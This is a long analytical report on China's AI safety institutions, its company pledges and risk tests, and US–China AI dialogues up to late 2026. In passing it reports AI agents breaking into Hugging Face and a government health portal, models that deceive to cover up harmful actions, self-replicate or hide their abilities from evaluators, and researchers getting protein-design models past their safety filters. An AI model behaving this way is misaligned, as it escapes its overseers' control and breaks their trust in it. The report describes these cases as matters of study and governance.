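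Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed the extinction statement in 2023 and now works with the Asia Society, thought the best proposal of the week came from a session on cooperation over AGI. Speakers there drew on private international law, the rules that decide which country's law applies when a dispute crosses borders. In their view, countries need a common list of incident types, a standard reporting form, and agreed levels at which a report becomes urgent, but they do not need the same AI rules. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set procedures for encounters between their ships while remaining enemies. The proposal requires much less trust than the international audits in the Beijing red lines, although governments would still have to admit that an incident had happened.

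### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC in July 2025 but gave few details. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO is an intergovernmental body separate from the UN, though it invokes the principles of the UN Charter. Its reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia.

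WAICO's purpose is mainly development. The three aims China gave in 2025 were cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinated governance. Alongside WAICO, Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, presents WAICO as a stronger voice for developing countries. Coordinated governance could include safety, but nothing in the announced programme resembles the testing of frontier models.

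Graylin thinks Beijing intends the organisation to rival the UN, which had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days earlier, and to set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. In practice, he expects it to complement the UN, whose proposed fund for AI in poor countries would pay for much the same things. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the organisation a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, and wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground.

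Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new organisation, WAICO, will replace CnAISDA as China's main body on AI safety. That has not happened so far. Both were active in Shanghai in July 2026, and they do different jobs. WAICO is for governments that want access to AI, while CnAISDA is for scientists and testing institutes. The prediction could still come true in a weaker sense, because WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and the president's backing, and CnAISDA has none of these.

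### Influence at home or a voice abroad?

Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA a significant victory for a small group that had long warned about catastrophic risk, even though they think the government mainly wanted a place in global discussions. Both can be true of its founding, but they would lead to different developments afterward. If the advocates were gaining influence, frontier safety should receive money and authority inside China, where foreigners would hardly notice. If the state mostly wanted a voice, the growth should be in conferences, English-language websites and international bodies.

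CnAISDA and WAICO fit the second prediction well. CnAISDA has a foreign audience and apparently no resources of its own, and WAICO exists to win partners among developing countries. Xi also appeared in Shanghai while Washington was playing down the UN's role in AI governance, which gave China a good opportunity to present itself as the responsible power.

The domestic evidence supports the advocates more than one might expect. CAICT added deception and loss of control to a benchmark for Chinese companies, and TC260 put Zhou in charge of its new working group. Neither step does much for China's reputation abroad. Singer and colleagues had expected CnAISDA to have its real effect by raising the standing of its member institutions, which include CAICT and Zhou's laboratory. The network's contribution is hard to judge because both were working on safety before it existed and the Third Plenum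 had called for supervision anyway.

Graylin and Triolo both reported from Shanghai for the Asia Society but formed different impressions. Triolo saw a "major evolution" since 2025 and thought that China had largely settled the debate over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Graylin's contacts told him that regulators still understood safety mostly as control of information, and that company laboratories treated it as compliance with rules. Loss of control was largely absent from those laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

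Triolo and Graylin were mostly describing different people. Triolo wrote largely about Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Zeng's institute, while Graylin reported on companies and officials. The safety institutions have therefore grown in number and skill faster than they have gained influence over the companies that build the most capable models. This is closer to the second reading, but the advocates are still better placed than they were in 2023. If Beijing decides after an accident that it needs an independent tester, it will have at least three organisations to choose from.

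## How did relations between Washington and Beijing shape the work from 2023 to 2026?

Relations between Washington and Beijing determined how much use either government could make of the scientists' work. Scientists from the two countries kept meeting throughout these years, but their governments held one round of AI talks, in May 2024, and then none for more than two years. Private experts probably helped prepare one official result, the November 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. In 2025, unofficial meetings were almost the only talks on AI risk between the two countries. Official talks resumed in September 2026 under trade negotiators, and no scientist appears to have been involved. Restrictions by both governments also made direct contact riskier, and some of it moved to other countries.

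### From California to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Private experts had done some of the groundwork, mostly on weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for four years and sent summaries to both governments. The scientists most worried about loss of control had first met only the month before, at Ditchley Park, too late to influence the summit's agenda much.

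American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. A senior Chinese diplomat for American affairs led one delegation, and White House and State Department officials led the other. Washington said afterwards that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions. Neither delegation had the power to settle the other's complaint. IDAIS scientists had presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials two months earlier, but neither government mentioned red lines in its public account of the meeting.

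In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding is a better case for the influence of private experts. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already agreed on the principle, and Zeng Yi had asked the UN Security Council for it in 2023. It was already American policy, so the new element was Xi's public agreement. Beijing could conveniently have tested the idea first in a private dialogue that included a Chinese military academic, although no public record shows that it did.

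### The stall of 2025

The Trump administration did not continue the Geneva talks. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A few weeks later in South Korea, Xi told Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, and public accounts of the meeting were mostly about trade. Concordia AI thought Xi's remark might show interest in resuming the Geneva dialogue, and this turned out to be right.

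Scientists and private experts filled some of the gap. IDAIS met in Shanghai that July, and Track 2 groups met in Beijing in October and November to discuss the digital economy and biosecurity. Concordia AI also joined the Partnership on AI, the industry body that Baidu had left by 2020.

Chinese legal scholars, including the main drafters of two unofficial proposals for a Chinese AI law, published an article in *Science* with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They warned of "extreme risks" from misuse of open-source models and called for international cooperation. At a time when US officials were not asking people close to Chinese law-making for their views on frontier models, the article gave American readers an unusual chance to learn them.

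Joint laboratory work continued too. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested AI models that design proteins, using 429 laboratory-confirmed toxins and viral proteins. They got the models to reproduce harmful proteins despite their safety filters in up to 70 percent of attempts. The work did not require talks between the two governments, though either government could have made it much harder.

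The stall also affected how Chinese experts discussed AI risk. In an interview, Li Yan, who directs cyber research at a leading Chinese think tank on national security, named two global dangers, loss of control over self-learning AI and the risk that technological uncertainty would lead great powers to misjudge each other. Most of the interview was about American hostility, including the claim that Washington was treating China as it had once treated the Soviet Union. A reader in Washington could easily have stopped before the part about AI risk.

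### Restrictions and the people they affect

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025. American scientists may still speak at BAAI's conference or read its papers, but at least one American university reviewed its work with SenseTime after that company was listed in 2019. BAAI was a more serious loss for safety work than SenseTime because it had hosted Sam Altman and the IDAIS red lines meeting. BAAI was absent from the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai four months after its listing, though that may not have been the reason, since other institutions hosted the meeting.

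American bills went further than the export rules by targeting research itself. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning Americans from developing AI with Chinese institutions, including universities. Later that year the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal research money to scientists with recent ties to institutions in China and other rival countries, but Congress left it out of the final defence law. The act counted joint papers as ties, so the Stanford and Princeton researchers who worked on protein models might have had to choose between such projects and their grants. A failed bill can still discourage young researchers who expect a similar one to pass.

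China also discouraged contact. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly from fear that they would reveal confidential information. In October 2026 China introduced export controls on AI. Export controls can affect even conversations between scientists, because explaining an unpublished method to a foreign colleague may count as exporting it.

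On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and that China called the accusation "groundless".

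No scientist was publicly accused, but the dispute complicates safety research. A team testing whether an American model will lie or help with a cyberattack has to send it a very large number of questions and keep the answers, and someone looking for distillation would look for much the same pattern. Access has narrowed on the Chinese side for a different reason. Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a government database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. The ban probably makes it harder for Alibaba's researchers to compare their models with one of the main American ones.

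In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Chinese and American researchers have "increasingly limited" chances to engage directly. She worries that joining a discussion in good faith could make later travel or academic exchange harder. Her evidence is her experience at Tsinghua rather than a count of meetings or visas, but she is well placed to know because she attends these dialogues.

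### Trade negotiators take over

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao noted that the two governments had gone more than two years without one. Concern had grown on both sides after April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported from an Asia Society event that the governments had announced few details two months after the summit.

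At that event Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that the talks were worth having whatever they produced. Through dialogue, she said, Americans learn where Chinese AI is going, what has failed, and where its vulnerabilities are, and without that knowledge the United States could hardly exploit those vulnerabilities. This argument may be persuasive in Washington, but it describes what a Chinese security official might fear, and it could make a Chinese scientist hesitate to describe a failed experiment to an American.

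The first exchange took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部:中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) (roughly, "Commerce ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI"). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and said follow-up would also go through that mechanism. The round's other business included tariff cuts and a new trade council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

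Days later, Xi came to Washington on a state visit. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to the systems far beyond human ability that the Beijing AI Principles mentioned in 2019. The Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and included the same kind of channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, which otherwise match closely. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

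China's foreign ministry had led the Chinese side in the Geneva talks, and its officials have long worked with the scholars at Tsinghua. It had less to say in 2026. Its spokesman called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, another spokesperson told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn.

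Giving the AI talks to Bessent and He has advantages, because they meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But if trade talks break down, the AI talks could stop too. Scientists also have fewer established contacts in trade negotiations than in arms control diplomacy, where Brookings and Tsinghua have worked since 2019.

Even so, Bessent said in September that the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, which is close to the statement IDAIS scientists had signed in London in April. The scientists may have influenced the agenda, but officials had their own reasons for raising these subjects, above all Mythos and the July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

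### How an incident channel might work

Neither government has published a procedure. The comments that experts made to the American broadcaster VOA and to The Straits Times suggest roughly the following steps:

1. A company finds that its AI system has done something dangerous, and tells its own government. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, points out that both countries would first need rules that oblige major companies to do this.
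2. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
3. A designated official tells a counterpart in the other country.
4. The other government works out whether the account is true, and whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack.

Scientists would matter most in the second and last steps, because it takes technical expertise to tell from a server log whether an agent acted on orders. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions. CnAISDA has no known staff of its own, so one of its members or the national cybersecurity emergency team would more likely do the work.

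Washington and Beijing will find it difficult to agree on a threshold. Triolo would include an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A similar breach of a Chinese portal would meet Triolo's threshold but might not be serious enough to meet the one Chan expects.

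China already has part of a domestic system for handling AI emergencies. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines with four levels of severity and a duty to notify regulators of significant incidents. *AI Safety in China* gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level. The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. A Chinese official who followed them would therefore give the highest priority to a kind of incident that Americans might not accept as a safety matter, and would find no obvious place in them for an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory.

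Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy thinks the channel could be the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He told The Straits Times that it requires only an admission that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust. His argument is sound for accidents, which neither side wants, but weaker for deliberate attacks, because a government might use the channel to lie.

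Earlier hotlines have a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, therefore asks whether anyone will use the new channel. He also notes that it does not include companies, which is a serious gap because they would usually be the first to know of a problem.

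### What Chinese experts want, and what Americans expect

Xiao's article contains the most detailed public proposal from a Chinese expert. She proposes steps for each of the three kinds of risk in the International AI Safety Report. On misuse by criminals and terrorists, she wants the two governments to list types of critical infrastructure to protect and to try voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. On malfunctions, she wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly and compare methods of testing, incident reporting and release. On systemic risks, she suggests starting with children, employment and education, where the politics are easiest.

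The working group would help scientists most, because it would give them a regular place in the official channel. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand frontier risk while governments hold the power to act. She proposes emergency contact points between agencies as a first step. She also proposes meetings, online or in other countries, where experts can disagree without consequences for themselves or their institutions.

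Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. This would suit China better than the United States, which imposes most of them. But she criticises Beijing too, for calling for technical talks without publicly setting out an agenda, which she says left Americans proposing most of the topics. Criticism this direct, from someone with her ties to the state, suggests that at least some Chinese experts were frustrated with their own side.

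American analysts mostly expect small results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that relations allow. He argues that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so neither side will give up much. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for now. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said at a Brookings discussion that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms negotiators need.

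Chan also considers an AI treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he gives a different account of how competition affects the talks. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he says that Trump can approve the talks because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, the talks are in danger whenever that lead seems to shrink. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May. Trump met Xi twice more after the May summit while the gap was closing, so the danger had not yet materialised.

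Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggests that the two sides exchange methods for measuring loss of control, building test environments that AI agents cannot escape, and testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. China's Shanghai AI Laboratory has research to offer on the first of these. It tested 21 language models in situations that might lead a system to copy itself, such as a cut in its computing resources, and more than half showed a tendency to replicate without control.

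Chan told the same Brookings discussion that an official dialogue matters even if it looks limited at first, because it brings a "green light from the top in China". He was speaking of Beijing's willingness to engage, but the signal probably reaches private experts too. A meeting of trade officials may therefore matter to scientists mainly because it gives them a better idea of how much contact Beijing will tolerate.

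### What November produced

Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rule also covers chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. It could affect university teams as well as companies, and testing large models requires the same chips as training them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department, the Treasury, was therefore tightening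 restrictions while he led the dialogue. Xiao had warned against exactly this timing, but the presidents' meeting went ahead.

The main result of Shenzhen is Bessent's statement to CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If his account is right, the understanding is much broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

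The reported agreement on human control of military AI is also much less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese texts have used almost the same phrase since the science ministry's norms of 2021. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide on life and death") adds that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The Chinese may have agreed during the talks and left it out of their account, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise.

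Trump said that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be good, and that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it.

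An article on Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Officials who want to turn Bessent's sentence into a rule could start from the five levels of automation that the Chinese team proposed years earlier in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

The AI dialogue was to meet separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The China–US AI dialogue begins", 2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had prepared the agenda and list of participants through online and in-person meetings. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December, though a first round could reasonably end with nothing to announce. Without a published agenda or list of participants, it is impossible to tell whether scientists attended.

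Military contacts were more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November. Another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries were also working on an agreement to prevent accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Each of these groups had a name, a membership and a schedule, which the AI incident channel still lacked. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

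### Britain, Singapore and Australia

Other governments had meanwhile opened channels to China. British and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, the same month as Trump's visit. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) names the chairs as Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, and Chris Jones, a technology director at the British foreign office. China also sent its planning commission, its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and the British side included the department that oversees Britain's AI safety body. They agreed, in loose terms, to support practical cooperation and to keep in touch about global AI governance.

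With an arms control diplomat as chair, the British channel looks more like a security dialogue than the American one does. It came a month after the London meeting of IDAIS, although MLex does not list any scientists or connect the two events. Britain had long been in contact with Zeng and had invited China to Bletchley Park, which made such a dialogue easier to propose.

Singapore has done more for scientists directly. It hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus. In October 2025, Concordia AI gathered more than 50 people from governments, embassies, universities and companies there during a cybersecurity conference. Scientists who would have trouble getting an American visa can usually travel to Singapore, as can Americans whose universities discourage trips to China. Singapore therefore already offers the kind of third-country meetings that Xiao requested.

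These hosts are not neutral in the technology dispute. In November 2026 Britain, Singapore and Australia were among nine countries that signed an American-led declaration on protecting the AI supply chain from theft and diversion. *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency etnet, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry objected to exclusive "small circles" in AI. The signatories also planned a working group on AI safety and other subjects, on which China would have no seat.

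Beijing stayed in contact with the countries that signed the declaration. Within days, the Chinese and Australian prime ministers agreed to set up an AI dialogue on safety, governance and use, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* (roughly, "China and Australia to build an AI dialogue mechanism"). Australia has a practical interest in the subject after the breach of its health data portal. It could ask how China handles rogue agents, but the agent in the breach was American, so questions about it would have to go to OpenAI and Washington.

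## How far did the change go beyond words?

The change went furthest in research. Chinese laboratories now publish regularly on deception, self-replication and AI-aided weapons, and a few test other developers' models for these dangers. Companies have signed safety pledges but publish little that would let anyone check whether they keep them. The government has described the risk of losing control of AI in growing detail, but its binding rules still mostly address other harms.

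### Counting papers

The main evidence that research grew is a count by Concordia AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* gives an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the seven months before. The count covers preprints and published papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, and only those about large models or AI for science.

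That rule leaves out safety work on smaller models, including much of the research on how models work internally. It also includes much work that has little to do with catastrophe, such as watermarks for AI-written text and deepfake detection. Of the fifteen papers a month counted as frontier safety, a good deal fewer are therefore about loss of control or weapons. The count also began in April 2023, when researchers everywhere were moving to large models, so part of the rise probably reflects that shift.

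The growth came from a small number of groups. Concordia AI counted a group as important if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three such papers in a year. Its list shrank from 13 groups to 11 between October 2023 and spring 2024, largely because it had raised its standard for inclusion. It dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, including a team at ByteDance.

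Concordia AI takes part in the field it measures. It co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, its staff contributed to a Peking University paper on deception by AI, and its standing abroad depends partly on having Chinese safety research to report. But it published its dataset and selection rules, so others can redo the count. The 2025 edition of its survey ran up to June of that year, and another edition followed in July 2026. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, also describes technical safety research as still growing in October 2026.

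The content of the papers is better evidence than their number. In a March 2025 preprint, a team that included Xu Wei of Tsinghua put 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more prone to deceive. According to Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners later built a test of hacking ability on networks of several machines with real defences. Seven leading models managed some simple break-ins, but none got past the defences, and the team concluded that AI was not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion soon looked outdated, because by April 2026 the IDAIS scientists were warning of state-level attacks within a year.

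ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money holds this research back more than ideology does. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, but the 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the Party's leadership, so independent safety groups have "basically no money". Outside a few posts and poorly funded doctoral places, graduates who care about AI risk are expected to find a "real" job. If this is right, doctoral students could keep publishing more papers while few of them make a career of the research.

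### What companies promised

Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024. AI Frontiers found in late 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled them.

A Chinese version followed on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies endorsed the "AI Safety Commitments" of an industry alliance that works with CAICT. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. According to Concordia AI, the companies pledged to:

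1. fund dedicated safety teams;
2. test models rigorously, including by attacking them;
3. strengthen data security;
4. secure their software and hardware;
5. be more open and allow outside oversight;
6. advance frontier safety research, particularly on AI agents and robots.

These pledges put less emphasis on setting risk thresholds in advance than the Seoul text does, so a company could keep all six without saying what would make it hold back a model. CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

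The alliance released a revised text at the Shanghai conference that July, with the backing of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions. The new text added a pledge to join international dialogue. Its sixth pledge now covered preventing risks "in frontier fields", but no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define the risks.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek signed the renewal. AI Frontiers describes it as conspicuously absent, while Concordia AI writes that five newcomers, including Honor and ZTE, joined the original 17, which would include DeepSeek. Both could be right if the alliance's website kept the earlier names and AI Frontiers looked only at who signed the second time. Either way, DeepSeek's position on the newer text is unclear.

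The website also lists 43 common practices for carrying out the pledges, but the descriptions are too general to show what any one company does. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the pledges. The exception is the pledge of openness, because anyone can look for the results.

### What companies published

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For 31 of them, the firm found a safety result specific to that model, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The firm did not count statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety.

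The 3.6 percent figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) (roughly, "A disclosure gap in China's AI safety tests") explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results toward its other sizes and versions. A company that tested one model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score one in ten. The total also includes 116 research models. Companies may also have run tests that they did not publish.

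The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous abilities in all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how versions are counted. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a proposal for Chinese regulation, adds that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before releasing the weights of its V3.2 model. DeepSeek says in a general document on its training that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses, but outsiders cannot match that statement to a particular model.

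Foreign companies publish more. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 AI companies had frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These documents set out the tests and precautions that a developer means to adopt as its models improve, but they are only statements of intent. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, which mainly criticizes China, also says that many frontier companies have abandoned the promises they made at international summits. SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American developers, so the fair comparison is between a few leading American laboratories, which have published safety reports for some major launches, and Chinese rivals that mostly have not.

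Incidents are even harder to find out about. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for them. He found accounts of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and sometimes crashed internal systems, but none of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. This is weak evidence that no agent has done so, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American companies have no general federal duty to tell the public either, though OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents publicly in 2026.

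The companies do not always decide what to publish. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published a list of software weaknesses that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases.

Companies began to change their practices in the second half of 2026. GLM-5.3 had a staged release, and in October Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their tasks, and limits on cyber offence in Kimi, Moonshot AI's model. These steps came after the Mythos model and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what such systems could do, so the companies may have been responding to those events more than to their own pledges.

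### A framework and two sets of tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers seven dangers: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. For each one it sets yellow and red lines of the kind Zhou Bowen had proposed in 2024. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control the release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

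The framework includes much of what the Seoul commitments required, but it is voluntary guidance for companies, written by a state-backed laboratory and a non-profit. Its main practical result is a set of tests in which the laboratory evaluated 18 leading Chinese and foreign models and found some in the yellow zones but none across a red line. AI Frontiers called the tests a significant step because Chinese testers had previously done little on deception or weapons, but judged that Chinese testing was still far behind British and American work. It also noted that the laboratory used software from Britain's AI safety institute. An update in February 2026 added agents that change as they build up their own memory and tools, and a scenario in which a model short of computing resources might copy itself.

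Concordia AI's risk monitor tracks models over time, scoring them on cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control and combining the scores into risk indices. Over the year before its first results, the highest index on record rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team peaked early in cyber offence and then fell. Publishing this comparison suggests that Concordia AI was not merely trying to flatter Chinese developers.

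New tests may account for part of the severalfold rise that the monitor showed in August 2026, because Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform less than a month earlier.

CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and confirmed that weak safeguards are a practical problem. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in about a third of attempts, and almost a tenth of the answers could do real harm without any changes. Foreign critics complain of much the same weakness in Chinese models.

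### Where loss of control ranks

CAICT published those results in November 2025 with a 58-page report on AI safety, which ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | Severity and likelihood | CAICT's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, high likelihood | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
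| Medium to low | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Limited threat or early technology | Uses of AI still at the trial stage |

The ranking contradicts the claim that Chinese institutions have put loss of control at the centre of their work. It is compatible with their taking the risk seriously, and CAICT asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A planner who multiplies harm by probability could still object to the ranking, since a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a near-certain leak of customer data. The report does not mention AI and weapons of mass destruction, although CAICT's head had warned of them in July. CAICT acknowledges that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on frontier risks.

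The internet regulator has gone further. Under its guidance, the standards committee TC260 publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that the first version, published in September 2024, included substantial discussion of frontier risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 version added a scheme for grading risks that regulators of particular industries are meant to adapt.

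In the third version, of 14 September 2026, the committee describes models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities. It also explains how a poorly monitored agent with access to networks and files could take real actions outside its limits. This is close to what the IDAIS scientists signed in Shanghai a year earlier. But CAICT and the regulator are different bodies, and their texts are ten eventful months apart, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing changed their mind.

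The framework is not binding, and SemiAnalysis points out that it sets no requirements based on a model's capabilities. Chinese regulators readily write binding rules against familiar harms. In 2026 they banned companies from offering minors virtual partners or family members, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes. They also dropped draft requirements that industry would have found hard to meet.

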